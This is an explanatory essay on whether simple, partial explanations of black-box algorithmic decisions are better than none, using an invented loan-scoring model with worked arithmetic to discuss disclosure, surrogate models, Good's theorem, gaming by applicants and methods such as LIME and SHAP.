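# Black-box algorithmic decisions: are simple, partial explanations better than none?

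## What is a black-box decision, and what would count as a partial explanation of it?

Many organisations now use statistical models to help make decisions about people. Banks use them to approve loans, employers to sort job applications, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and public agencies to choose which tax returns to audit. A *black-box model* is a decision model whose workings are unavailable to the person judging it, because the operator keeps them secret, they are too complex to follow, or both. A black-box decision is a decision based on such a model.

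Most people who write rules for these systems want operators to explain them. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) cites a review of more than 80 sets of AI ethics guidelines and non-binding rules, of which 87% mention transparency. The paper also criticizes such documents for concentrating on what to do and leaving technologists to work out how. In practice, people mostly receive a short notice that a computer was involved, a list of the data it used, or a line or two of reasons. Each of these is a *partial explanation*, meaning true but incomplete information about how a model or one of its decisions came about. Such an explanation may make the operator more accountable for its decisions, or only make those decisions easier to accept.

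### From an application to a refusal

A scoring model combines facts about a person (its inputs) into a number (the score). In most modern systems, the rule for combining them comes from data. The developer collects past cases, picks an outcome to predict, such as loan repayment, and runs a learning procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions fit the past cases as well as possible.

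A score leads to a decision only once somebody has set a rule for using it or is given the job of deciding. Often the rule is a threshold, and any score above it means yes. In other cases, a member of staff looks at the score and then decides. Bell and colleagues describe a system at Portugal's national employment agency that rates unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more as low, medium or high. Job counsellors see the rating and then choose the retraining or job-search help.

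A hypothetical lender approves a loan when the predicted probability of repayment is 0.75 or more. Its model has two inputs: whether the applicant has a past default (an earlier debt left unpaid) and whether the applicant's employment record has a gap. These inputs divide applicants into four groups. Half the applicants have a past default, 30% have a gap, and the two are independent.

| Past default | Employment gap | Share of applicants | Predicted probability of repayment | Decision |
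|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 35% | 0.95 | approve |
| no | yes | 15% | 0.85 | approve |
| yes | no | 35% | 0.80 | approve |
| yes | yes | 15% | 0.40 | refuse |

The whole model fits on one line. Write D = 1 for a past default and G = 1 for a gap, and 0 otherwise:

score = 0.95 − 0.15 D − 0.10 G − 0.30 D G

The last term is an *interaction*, meaning that it takes effect only when both facts hold. Because of it, a gap lowers an applicant's score by 0.10 if she has never defaulted and by 0.40 if she has. The threshold matters as much as the formula. If the lender raised it from 0.75 to 0.82, refusals would increase from 15% of applicants to 50% with no change to the model.

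In this invented population, employment gaps are more common among women. If past defaults are equally common among men and women with the same employment record, women will make up a larger share of those refused than of the applicants, even though the model has no input for sex.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

A model this small can still be a black box to the applicant. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and complexity that even trained readers can't follow.

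A simple decision system can still be a black box if its workings are kept secret. American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), any trained reviewer could assess COMPAS if trade secret protection didn't prevent it. Such secrets are also unusually hard to uncover. A rival manufacturer can buy a product and take it apart, but Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, observe that a decision system leaves behind only individual results, scattered over many people who each see their own.

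Opacity that comes from a lack of expertise depends on the reader. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) treats opacity in general as a relation between a person and a system, and uses the term "shallow opacity" for the kind that affects only users. The lender's analyst can read the formula above at a glance, but an applicant who has never seen an interaction term may need someone to interpret it for her, even if she has a copy.

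Complexity is harder to remove, because neither a court order nor a hired expert can do it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that in machine learning the rule emerges from the data, sometimes in ways no human can explain. A large model may have billions of parameters and no line that corresponds to "a gap matters more after a default".

Cofone and Strandburg argue that complexity is the real obstacle to explanation less often than operators suggest. They point out that the operator chose the complex model and that a simpler one often performs only slightly worse, though they grant that a trade-off exists. Even for the most opaque model, an operator can disclose its objective, its training data and its errors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 conference, reports three reasons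 the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez has given why developers use models that nobody can view whole. Such models can be more accurate for material like images and sound, large systems contain many interacting models, and training a black box and offering a partial view of it afterwards is more convenient. Convenience is a weak reason for not explaining a decision to an applicant who was refused.

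So it matters why a decision is opaque. A partial explanation may be the best anyone can offer if no one can understand the model, but if the operator is keeping a secret, it is a compromise with someone who could say more. An operator with a secret to keep has an obvious interest in claiming that no one can understand the model.

### Degrees of disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg argue that an operator, or a law, has to settle what information about an algorithm to release, when, to whom and on what legal grounds, although people often talk as though the algorithm is either disclosed or not. The table below runs roughly from the least information to the most.

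| What the lender discloses | In the loan example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses a model | "A computer model assessed your application" | That there is an automated decision to ask about |
| The kinds of data | Credit history and employment record | Whether the lender draws on irrelevant or forbidden data |
| Purpose and error rates | The model predicts repayment; how often it errs, overall and by sex | Whether it works well enough, and for whom it works badly |
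| The main factors | Past default, employment gap | Whether these are defensible grounds |
| Reasons for one decision | "You have a past default and an employment gap" | Whether the facts about oneself are right |
| A counterfactual | "Without the gap, you would have got the loan" | Whether the obstacle is one that the applicant could remove or dispute |
| A surrogate | A simple rule that imitates the model | How the model probably treats other people |
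| Code and parameters | The formula and the program that applies it | Everything, given the skill and the means to run it |
| An interpretable model | A formula short enough for the reader to follow | The whole rule, with no separate explanation |

Some of these are *system-level disclosures*, which describe the model as a whole. The reasons and the counterfactual are *case-level explanations*, which cover why one person got a particular result. No step includes another, so an applicant can have a good counterfactual and know nothing about error rates.

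Descriptions near the top of the table can easily be true but useless. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a hiring system whose operator says that it follows a principle of fairness. No one can tell from that description whether the training data favoured one group.

Error rates are much more informative, and Cofone and Strandburg want operators to publish them by default, broken down by group and by type of error. If the loan model's predicted probabilities are accurate, 6% of all applicants are refused but would have repaid (0.15 × 0.40), and 11% get a loan and fail to repay it. The lender eventually learns who failed to repay, but it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Cofone and Strandburg anticipate this gap. They think an operator that can produce no error figures at all has already failed a minimum standard. The distribution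 of outcomes across groups is observable in any case. For example, anyone with the lender's records could count the women it refused.

Case-level explanations pose a different difficulty, because even a true reason can mislead. American lenders who refuse credit must state a specific reason, and they draw on standard lists. Bell and colleagues quote one entry, "Too many recently opened accounts with balances". An applicant can check such a reason against her own records, and if it is false she has grounds for *contestation*, which means getting the decision reviewed or reversed. But if the invented lender gave "past default" as its only reason for a refusal, that reason would be true and still misleading, because 70% of applicants with a past default get their loan.

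### Explaining a model after the fact

Reasons, counterfactuals and surrogates for a complex model are usually *post-hoc explanations*, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is finished, without changing it. An *interpretable model* needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, in its account of the conference, illustrates the difference by imagining a black box and a simple model side by side. A developer can discard the black box and use the simple model to make the predictions. Or the developer can keep the black box for the predictions and explain them with the simple model, fitted to match the black box as closely as possible. A simple model used this second way is called a *surrogate*.

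The value of a partial explanation depends on its *fidelity*, which is how closely it matches what the model actually does. For a surrogate, the simplest measure of fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the model. A poor surrogate can still score well on this measure. The rule "approve everyone" agrees with the loan model for 85% of applicants, but it is wrong about everyone the model rejects, and they are the people most likely to want an explanation.

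Agreement on decisions can also hide disagreement about how the model reached them. Take a surrogate that drops the interaction term:

surrogate score = 0.95 − 0.15 D − 0.10 G

The explanation gets all four decisions right, so its fidelity on decisions is 100%. But for an applicant with both a default and a gap, it gives a score of 0.70, while the model gives 0.40. She would conclude that she had missed the threshold by 0.05, when she actually missed it by 0.35. A fidelity figure means little unless readers know what the explanation has to match (decisions, scores or the way the inputs combine) and for which people.

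Fidelity measures how closely the explanation matches the model, which is separate from how accurately the model predicts who repays. A faithful explanation of a bad model is still useful.

The philosopher Boris Babic, who spoke alongside Doshi-Velez, doubts that post-hoc accounts explain anything. He compares them to a court clerk saying that a judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. A rule about shirts might fit a series of past refusals even if the judge never looked at a shirt. This is a strong objection to explanations that merely fit past decisions. It is weaker against a counterfactual that somebody has checked by running the model again with one input changed, because the result is at least a fact about the model's behaviour.

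### Why published code can leave a model unexplained

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code, which is usually what "publishing everything" means, is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The reason is clearest in machine learning, where the code sets out the learning method, but the rule that decides people's cases is in the parameters that the method produced from the data. If the invented lender published its training program, a reader would learn that it fits a formula with an interaction term to past loans, but would not learn the four numbers in that formula.

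One real example is the code that the social network X published in January 2026 for the feed that selects posts for its users. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the announcement to January 20 and reports that the system uses an architecture taken from Grok-1, a language model. In the version X published in 2023, the ranking rule was explicit and the company gave the weights. A reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. In the 2026 version, a trained model estimates how likely a user is to like or share a post, and the score comes from those estimates. X withheld the new weights "for security reasons". heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that readers of the release could tell that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not how strongly.

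After X published the code for its algorithm, the researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model". The training data were also missing. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, said in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier releases had contained visible preferences for Elon Musk's posts. But if a model learns from users' reactions that anger holds attention, he explained, no line of code will show that bias.

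Adding the parameters would complete the explanation of the loan formula, which needs only four numbers. Publishing a network's billions of parameters would end the secrecy but leave the network just as complex. Flaws can also go unnoticed in public code that uses no machine learning. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security hole in software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The code was public, skilled programmers worked with it regularly, and everyone agreed on what it should do, yet the hole went unnoticed for two and a half years.

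Publishing a rule also does not prove that the operator followed it in a given case. An LSE blog post gives the example of a computerised lottery. A reviewer can confirm from the code that the program calls for a random draw, but cannot recreate the state of the machine at that moment, and so cannot confirm that the right ticket won. Kroll and colleagues propose building in the evidence from the start, using cryptographic techniques that let an operator commit to a rule in advance and later prove that it applied that rule, without revealing it. This assures a person of consistent treatment, but does not give her a reason for the decision, and the rule may still be a bad one.

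### Accountable to whom?

People usually defend disclosure in the name of accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, thought the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still secures redress. But consequences must be possible, or the actor is only providing information.

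Bovens wrote his definition of accountability with public bodies in mind, but it also fits a private lender fairly well. The actor is the lender, not the model, because a model cannot owe anyone a justification. A letter stating "past default, employment gap" meets only part of the definition. If the applicant cannot question anyone, or if nobody can reverse the refusal or penalise the lender, she has a partial explanation but no accountability. Bovens similarly says that transparency in general may give a forum the information it needs but does not itself amount to scrutiny by that forum.

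What counts as enough information therefore depends on who will use it. Bell and colleagues stress that a system can be transparent to one group and not to another. A refused applicant wants to know whether the lender had her facts right and what she could do next. A counsellor in the Portuguese employment office needs to know when to set a risk rating aside. A regulator needs error rates by group, and sometimes the data and the code, which would be of little use to most people. The public needs enough information to judge whether the lender should use such a model at all.

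Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure ideal. But the public includes the lender's competitors and applicants who might exploit the details, so for sensitive material Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosure to independent auditors, expert agencies, or a court that restricts who may see the evidence. Each of these intermediaries can fail the people it represents, and they advise paying attention to how auditors are funded.

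Doshi-Velez and Babic go further and question whether the affected person needs to understand the mechanism at all. Patients take medicines without knowing how they work, because they trust the testing and regulation behind them. The comparison is fair where a competent regulator has done the testing, but for many scoring models, nobody outside the company has done any.

An individual can also learn only so much from her own case, however good the explanation. Kroll and colleagues note that some properties of a rule, including discrimination, show up only across many people. A woman whom the invented lender refuses could receive an accurate list of reasons, a correct counterfactual and her exact score. She still couldn't tell from these whether women are over-represented among the refused, because that takes figures for all the applicants.

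## Why might a little information be better than none?

The practical argument for partial explanations is that each piece of information about a decision lets people challenge it in another way. A refused applicant who does not know that a model scored her, for example, can complain only about the refusal itself. The theoretical argument rests on a theorem about the value of free information, which holds only under conditions that lenders and applicants often fail to meet.

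### From a notice to a complaint

Even a bare notice gives a person someone to ask. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe the notices Facebook began showing in October 2019 to users who wanted to know why they were seeing an advertisement. A user might learn that she was on a list a particular organisation had uploaded on a particular day. Kim and Routledge call this "better than nothing" but too unspecific to be meaningful. That seems right, though she now has the name of an organisation to write to.

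Without disclosure, people depend on luck to find out that a decision may be unfair. When Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card in 2019, he received a credit limit 20 times as high as hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm. She had grounds for complaint because she could compare her limit with his, but most applicants never see anyone else's result.

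A list of the data that a model uses can reveal other faults. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, say that an explanation should let an observer tell how much a particular input influenced the result. An observer with a list of factors can spot a forbidden input, such as race, or an irrelevant one. Their example of the latter is a surgeon who refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. The observer can also notice a missing input, as when a lender turns someone down without looking at her credit report.

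Goldman Sachs, which developed the card with Apple, responded to the complaint by saying it did not base decisions on factors like gender. The invented lender could truthfully say the same, however many women it refuses. Its list doesn't show how many that is, but someone who reads "employment gap" on it can at least suspect that the lender refuses women more often and ask for the figures.

A lender that gives a reason for a decision makes a claim that other people can test. Suppose it tells an applicant that it refused her because of a past default and an employment gap. If somebody else with the same two facts got a loan, the reason was false or incomplete. Such evidence matters in law because, as Doshi-Velez and Kortz explain, an American who brings a complaint must generally allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. A partial explanation can therefore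 lead to a fuller one. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, raises the same difficulty by asking how anyone will know that there is something to explain if an algorithm wrongly denies someone a loan.

Having to give reasons may also change how the lender builds its model. A lender that must print "employment gap" on its refusal letters has to decide beforehand whether it is willing to defend that reason, and may drop it from the model. This is the least certain part of the argument. Doshi-Velez and Kortz cite research in which having to explain a decision had both good and bad effects on people's choices, and a lender could respond by choosing factors that sound respectable over factors that predict repayment. Explaining also takes time. They note that new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not, because they make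 fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

### Why free information should not hurt

According to Good's theorem in decision theory, true information cannot lower the expected payoff of a rational person deciding alone, provided it takes no money, time or effort to get. The theorem is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967.

Suppose a person must choose one act from several and can first hear a message. Let P(m) be the probability, in her view, that the message will be m. Let EU(a | m) be the expected utility of act a given that message, meaning the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability once she has heard m. If she chooses without listening, she has to pick one act to cover every possible message, so the best she can get is

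value of choosing now = max over a of [ Σ P(m) × EU(a | m) ]

If she listens first, she can pick the best act for each message:

value of listening first = Σ P(m) × [ max over a of EU(a | m) ]

Listening cannot be worth less than not listening, because whatever the message, the act a listener picks after hearing it is at least as good, given that message, as the act she would have picked without it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, reduces the proof to the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to a government that wants the highest total income after tax. If each state gets the tax regime that maximizes its own after-tax income, the total cannot be lower than under a single regime for the whole country.

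Information is "free" here only if getting it takes no money, time or other resources. It can be unreliable, as long as the listener allows for that. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a racing tip, which is worth hearing even from a poor tipster if the bettor has an opinion about how often the tipster is right. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to information that leaves a person less than certain of what she has learned.

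Good compared some information with none, whereas the statistician Blackwell (1951) had earlier compared two sources of information in *Comparison of Experiments*. He counted one source as more informative than another if people can do at least as well with it, whatever decision they face. He proved that a source is more informative if someone who has it could reproduce the other by degrading it, for example by adding random noise. The converse also holds, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved it without limiting the number of possible outcomes.

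A summary of the loan formula is a degraded copy in this sense, because anyone who has the formula could write the summary. So for a rational reader with unlimited time, the formula is at least as good as the summary, and the summary is at least as good as no explanation. Many partial explanations can't be ranked this way. For example, a counterfactual is more useful than error rates to an applicant deciding whether to dispute a refusal, but less useful to a regulator deciding whether to investigate.

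### A refused applicant with ten fields to check

Suppose the invented lender holds ten fields of data about a refused applicant. Its model uses two of them, the past default and the employment gap, but the applicant does not know which two. Checking a field costs her 20 in time and fees, and the loan is worth 500 to her. There is a 10% chance that one of the two fields the model uses contains an error. Correcting it would reverse the refusal, because the model approves anyone who has only a default or only a gap.

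If the lender tells her nothing, each field has a 1% chance of containing the error that matters. Checking a field is worth 500 × 0.01 = 5 and costs 20, so she checks none. Even if she had checked nine fields and found them correct, checking the tenth would be worth only about 5.50.

If the lender names the two fields, each has a 5% chance of containing the error, and each check is worth 25. She checks both for 40, gets back 50 on average, and gains 10. (She gains 11 if she stops as soon as she finds an error.)

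| What the lender tells her | What she does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Checks nothing | 0 |
| One of the two fields in use, chosen at random | Checks that field | +5 |
| Both fields in use | Checks both | +10 |
| A field that the model does not use | Checks that field | −20 |

The proof works the same way in this example. The lender could name any of 45 pairs of fields. An applicant who picked a pair herself, without hearing from the lender, would lose 30 on average, because the checks would cost 40 and be worth 10. She would gain 10 by checking the two fields the lender names, but she can do that only if she gets the message.

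She gains only on average, and nine times in ten she will spend 40 and find nothing wrong. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about the racing tip, which may mislead the bettor in a particular race even though he was right to listen.

### Four conditions, and how each can fail

The last row of the table shows that information can leave her worse off than being told nothing. She can be sure it won't only if the information is true, no interested party has selected it, she knows it is incomplete, and she can use it.

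False information hurts her only if she trusts it more than it deserves. If the lender sometimes names fields that the model ignores, she can discount what it tells her. A check costs 20 and is worth 25 if the model uses the named field and nothing if it does not, so she should pay for one only if she thinks the lender is right more than 80% of the time. If she trusts the lender completely and it is right half the time, she loses 7.50 per check on average.

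Even true information can hurt the applicant if the lender chooses which truth to tell. Suppose the lender knows, but she does not, that the 10% chance of an error is split into 9% for the employment record and 1% for the past default. The lender dislikes disputes, so it always gives the past default as its reason. She assumes that both fields are equally likely to be wrong and pays 20 to check the past default, but her expected return is only 5, so she loses 15 on average. She would not have paid if she had known that the lender always gives this reason. Ahmed and Salow cite work by Geanakoplos, who traced failures of Good's theorem to faults in how people process information, including a tendency to take signals at face value.

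Economists have a theory of how one person can influence another purely by choosing what information to provide. Kamenica's (2019) review of it assumes an audience that knows how the information was produced and responds rationally, yet even this audience can end up doing what the sender wants. In the standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he chooses how to investigate. He picks a method that incriminates all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of defendants, and because half of those are guilty, the judge convicts them all. She reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. The information has not hurt her, as Good's theorem requires, but the theorem covers only the person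 making the decision, and 30% of all defendants are now innocent people with a conviction.

The applicant must also realise that the lender has given her only part of the explanation. Suppose the odds are again 5% for each field, and the lender offers to review her whole file for 40. If it explains nothing, she accepts, because the review is worth 50 to her, and she gains 10 on average. If it tells her, truthfully, that her employment gap counted against her, she may take this to be the only reason. She then checks that one field for 20, usually finds it correct, and gives up, so her average gain is only 5. If she had understood that there were other reasons, she would have asked for the review anyway.

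Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which a person cannot tell exactly what she has learned. Imagine a clock face with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three numbers are even. A glance therefore gives her more reason to think the number is even when it is odd, and vice versa, so anyone betting on odd or even should not look first. Ahmed and Salow admit that philosophers disagree about whether perception works like this. But a vague explanation could mislead in a similar way if the reader cannot tell how vague it is.

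Finally, information that cannot change what she does is worth nothing to her. An applicant who cannot correct the lender's records gains nothing by learning which ones it used. Robbins doubts that applicants can do much even with a clear reason. If a lender cites a high ratio of debt to income, only someone who knows about lending can judge whether the ratio justifies a refusal, so he concludes that explanations should go primarily to the person using the algorithm. But the applicant can still check whether the figure is hers, and Robbins accepts in a footnote that an explanation may help people contest wrong decisions. If the time and effort she needs to understand the letter are worth more than 10 to her, she would do better to throw it away.

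Critics of transparency often object that seeing how a system works is not the same as holding anyone to account for it, and by Bovens's definition they are right. This is a reason to add a right of appeal, which withholding the explanation would not make more likely. The objection is more serious if lenders can use their explanations to persuade lawmakers that applicants need no appeal.

### Applicants who exploit what they learn

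Good's theorem assumes that a person's information affects nothing but her own choice. In lending, applicants may act on what they learn in ways that make the lender's predictions less accurate. Suppose the invented lender announces that it refuses people who have both a past default and an employment gap. Some of them could hide the gap by stretching the dates of their old jobs. The lender would then mistake them for applicants with a default but no gap and expect 80% of them to repay, when only 40% would.

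If all of them hid their gaps, the repayment rate in the merged group would be 68%. That is below the lender's 75% threshold, so the lender would refuse everyone with a past default, raising refusals from 15% of all applicants to half. The rate drops below the threshold once more than a third of them hide their gaps. This would mostly hurt honest applicants with a default and no gap, who would have got their loans if the lender had disclosed nothing.

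The danger of gaming depends on what the lender discloses. An applicant cannot easily hide a default that is on file with a credit bureau, and the lender can confirm employment dates with employers. Publishing error rates gives applicants little to exploit. Finding a job or paying off a debt is not cheating if it actually makes a person more likely to repay. A letter about one past decision reveals less than a published formula, although a broker who collected enough letters could work out a model this small. The possibility of gaming is a good reason to be careful with inputs that people can fake, but it does not justify hiding the model's existence or applicants' own data from them.

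### Is accuracy enough?

Some philosophers think explanations matter much less than accuracy. Buijsman (2026) reviews their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have often relied on treatments without understanding why they work, and that choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a system's results if the process behind them is reliable. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination from figures on outcomes alone, without understanding the model.

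London's argument is persuasive for medicine, where doctor and patient want the same thing, but a lender and a refused applicant want different things. A model that predicts repayment accurately serves the lender, but it may still have refused this applicant because of a mistake in her file. Krishnan has a point about the invented lender, since a count of refusals by sex would reveal more than the list of inputs. But that count is also partial information about the model, so her argument favours one kind of partial explanation over another.

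Buijsman replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides how to use its output. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a system that was 86% accurate. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% without help, because they mostly kept their first answer when they disagreed with the system. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. These results count against relying on accuracy alone, but they do not show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that current explanations usually fall short.

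He proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that the person who decides can explain the decision without referring to the system. This would work for a loan officer only if the reasons in her letter were the ones she based her decision on. If she simply followed the score and found reasons afterwards, the applicant would get reasons that had played no part in the decision.

Other philosophers argue that operators owe people explanations whether or not outcomes improve. Buijsman lists arguments based on autonomy, legitimacy and people's ability to speak up for themselves. Kim and Routledge base their argument on trust. They argue that when people let a company use their data, they cannot foresee what it will do with it, so their consent is incomplete. If the company is ready to explain its decisions afterwards, people have a reason to trust it, and this helps to complete their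 consent. Kim and Routledge therefore think Hansson should have received an account of the specific features behind her credit limit, not just a general assurance about gender.

Robbins argues instead that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the use of AI. He sees no need for reasons from a program that alerts emergency operators to a possible cardiac arrest. He reports that the program is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for the operators. A loan refusal does call for reasons, so he would not use machine learning for loan decisions. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write them into an ordinary program.

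This last step is too quick, because people can agree that past defaults and employment gaps are fair grounds for refusing a loan without knowing how much weight each should have. The invented lender could learn that a gap matters more after a default only from data. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as an applicant's height, without a full list of the good ones. Robbins does show that a lender which already knows the acceptable inputs should have to say why it needs a model that nobody can follow. Buijsman notes that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and some researchers would therefore use an interpretable model from the start.

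### Do people explain themselves any better?

A loan officer's mind is a black box too. Doshi-Velez and Kortz acknowledge that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, and recommend holding AI, for now, to a standard similar to the one for humans. London also thinks AI systems should not have to meet a higher standard than people do.

Holding algorithms to the same standard as people would still demand a lot of American lenders, who must already give reasons when they refuse credit. A lender could not escape that duty by arguing that its staff's decisions are opaque too. That argument works better against a ban on any decision that nobody can fully explain, since such a ban would rule out most human decisions.

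There are also reasons to demand more explanation of a model's decisions than of a loan officer's. A lender can rerun its model without the employment gap to see whether the decision changes, whereas an officer who says she would have approved the loan without the gap is guessing. And if the lender uses one model for everybody, a fault in it affects every applicant, not just those who deal with one careless officer. But an officer can usually state her main reason at once, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz warn that some explanations that people give easily are hard to get from a machine.

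## How is a simple explanation of a complex model produced?

Researchers and firms have to compute the reasons for a complex model's decision, usually by running the model on many cases and describing how the score changes. They commonly use four methods, each suited to a different question.

| Method | Question it answers | What the user must have | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | Roughly how does the model treat everybody? | The model's scores for a large set of cases | A simple formula, decision tree or set of rules |
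| LIME | Which facts matter for cases close to this one? | Scores for many altered copies of one case | A short list of facts with weights |
| SHAP | How far did each fact move this score from the average? | Scores for mixtures of this person's facts and other people's | One number per input |
| Counterfactual explanation | What is the smallest change that would have altered the result? | Scores for altered copies, and for a fast search the model's internal slopes | One or more altered versions of the case |

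The operator can use all of these methods without understanding the model's parameters, because it can enter any case and record the score. An applicant usually can't use them, because no lender will let her run thousands of invented applications through its model. In practice, the lender computes its own explanations, and an auditor can check them only with similar access.

### A simple model of the whole model

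*Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) describes how to build a global surrogate. The user runs the black box on a dataset, records its predictions, and trains an interpretable model to reproduce those predictions. This training doesn't use the actual outcomes for the people in the dataset.

The user also has to decide how simple the result should be. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the aim as choosing the simple model that minimises

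mismatch with the black box + λ × complexity

where complexity might be the number of rules or the depth of a decision tree, and λ sets how much mismatch the user will accept for a simpler model.

Suppose the lender wants a surrogate for its loan formula with one fixed effect for a past default, one for an employment gap, and no interaction. The usual way to fit it is least squares, which chooses the numbers that minimize the average squared difference between the two models' scores. Because the two inputs are independent in this population, each fitted effect is the average effect across applicants. A default lowers the score by 0.15 for the 70% of applicants without a gap and by 0.45 for the 30% with one. A gap lowers the score by 0.10 for the half of applicants without a default and by 0.40 for the half with one.

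effect of a default = 0.70 × (−0.15) + 0.30 × (−0.45) = −0.24

effect of a gap = 0.50 × (−0.10) + 0.50 × (−0.40) = −0.25

The average score is 0.80, and the surrogate must have the same average, so its starting value is 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.24 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.995. The whole surrogate is

surrogate score = 0.995 − 0.24 D − 0.25 G

| Past default | Employment gap | Share of applicants | Model | Surrogate | Difference |
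|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 35% | 0.95 | 0.995 | +0.045 |
| no | yes | 15% | 0.85 | 0.745 | −0.105 |
| yes | no | 35% | 0.80 | 0.755 | −0.045 |
| yes | yes | 15% | 0.40 | 0.505 | +0.105 |

The standard measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate captures:

R² = 1 − (average squared difference from the model) / (variance of the model's scores) = 1 − 0.004725 / 0.03225 ≈ 0.85

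Simply dropping the interaction from the lender's formula would give a much lower R² of 0.58, because the measure squares the differences and so penalises one large miss more than several small ones. (R² is about scores, however, and the fitted surrogate's 0.745 for people with only a gap falls just below the lender's threshold of 0.75.)

An R² of 0.85 is fairly ordinary. *When stakes are high* (2020) compares complex insurance models with simpler formulas on six datasets and reports R² values from 0.78 to 0.99. The complex models used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The researchers used these models to design the formulas but then fitted the formulas to the original outcomes, so they were not pure surrogates.

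A surrogate can also be a set of rules. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses the same procedure to produce one, training the rules on the labels that the black box predicted. Any surrogate lets the reader work out new cases for herself. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, call such simplified models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. They add that these models may mislead a reader who doesn't know where they stop being accurate.

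### A simple model of one case

A single surrogate has to average over people for whom a gap matters a little and people for whom it matters a lot. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) gives the motive for going smaller: a straight line may be a poor match for a complicated model as a whole but a good match within a small region. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to the region around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model that sorts cases into classes or predicts a number. It has five steps:

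1. Describe the case as a list of facts that are present, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of those facts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls as it gets less like the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted copies, using no more than a set number of facts.

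In the fourth step, the weight of a copy z of the original case x is

weight(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

and the fifth step looks for the formula that minimises

Σ weight(z) × [model(z) − formula(z)]²

The number σ determines what counts as close. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and a copy at distance 2 has only 0.02. If σ is 2, the weights are 0.78 and 0.37, so distant copies have much more influence on the answer. The user has to choose σ, the measure of distance and the number of facts to report.

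The resulting explanation is short. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94% of unseen messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal. The partial explanation was useful here because readers already knew that header words were irrelevant.

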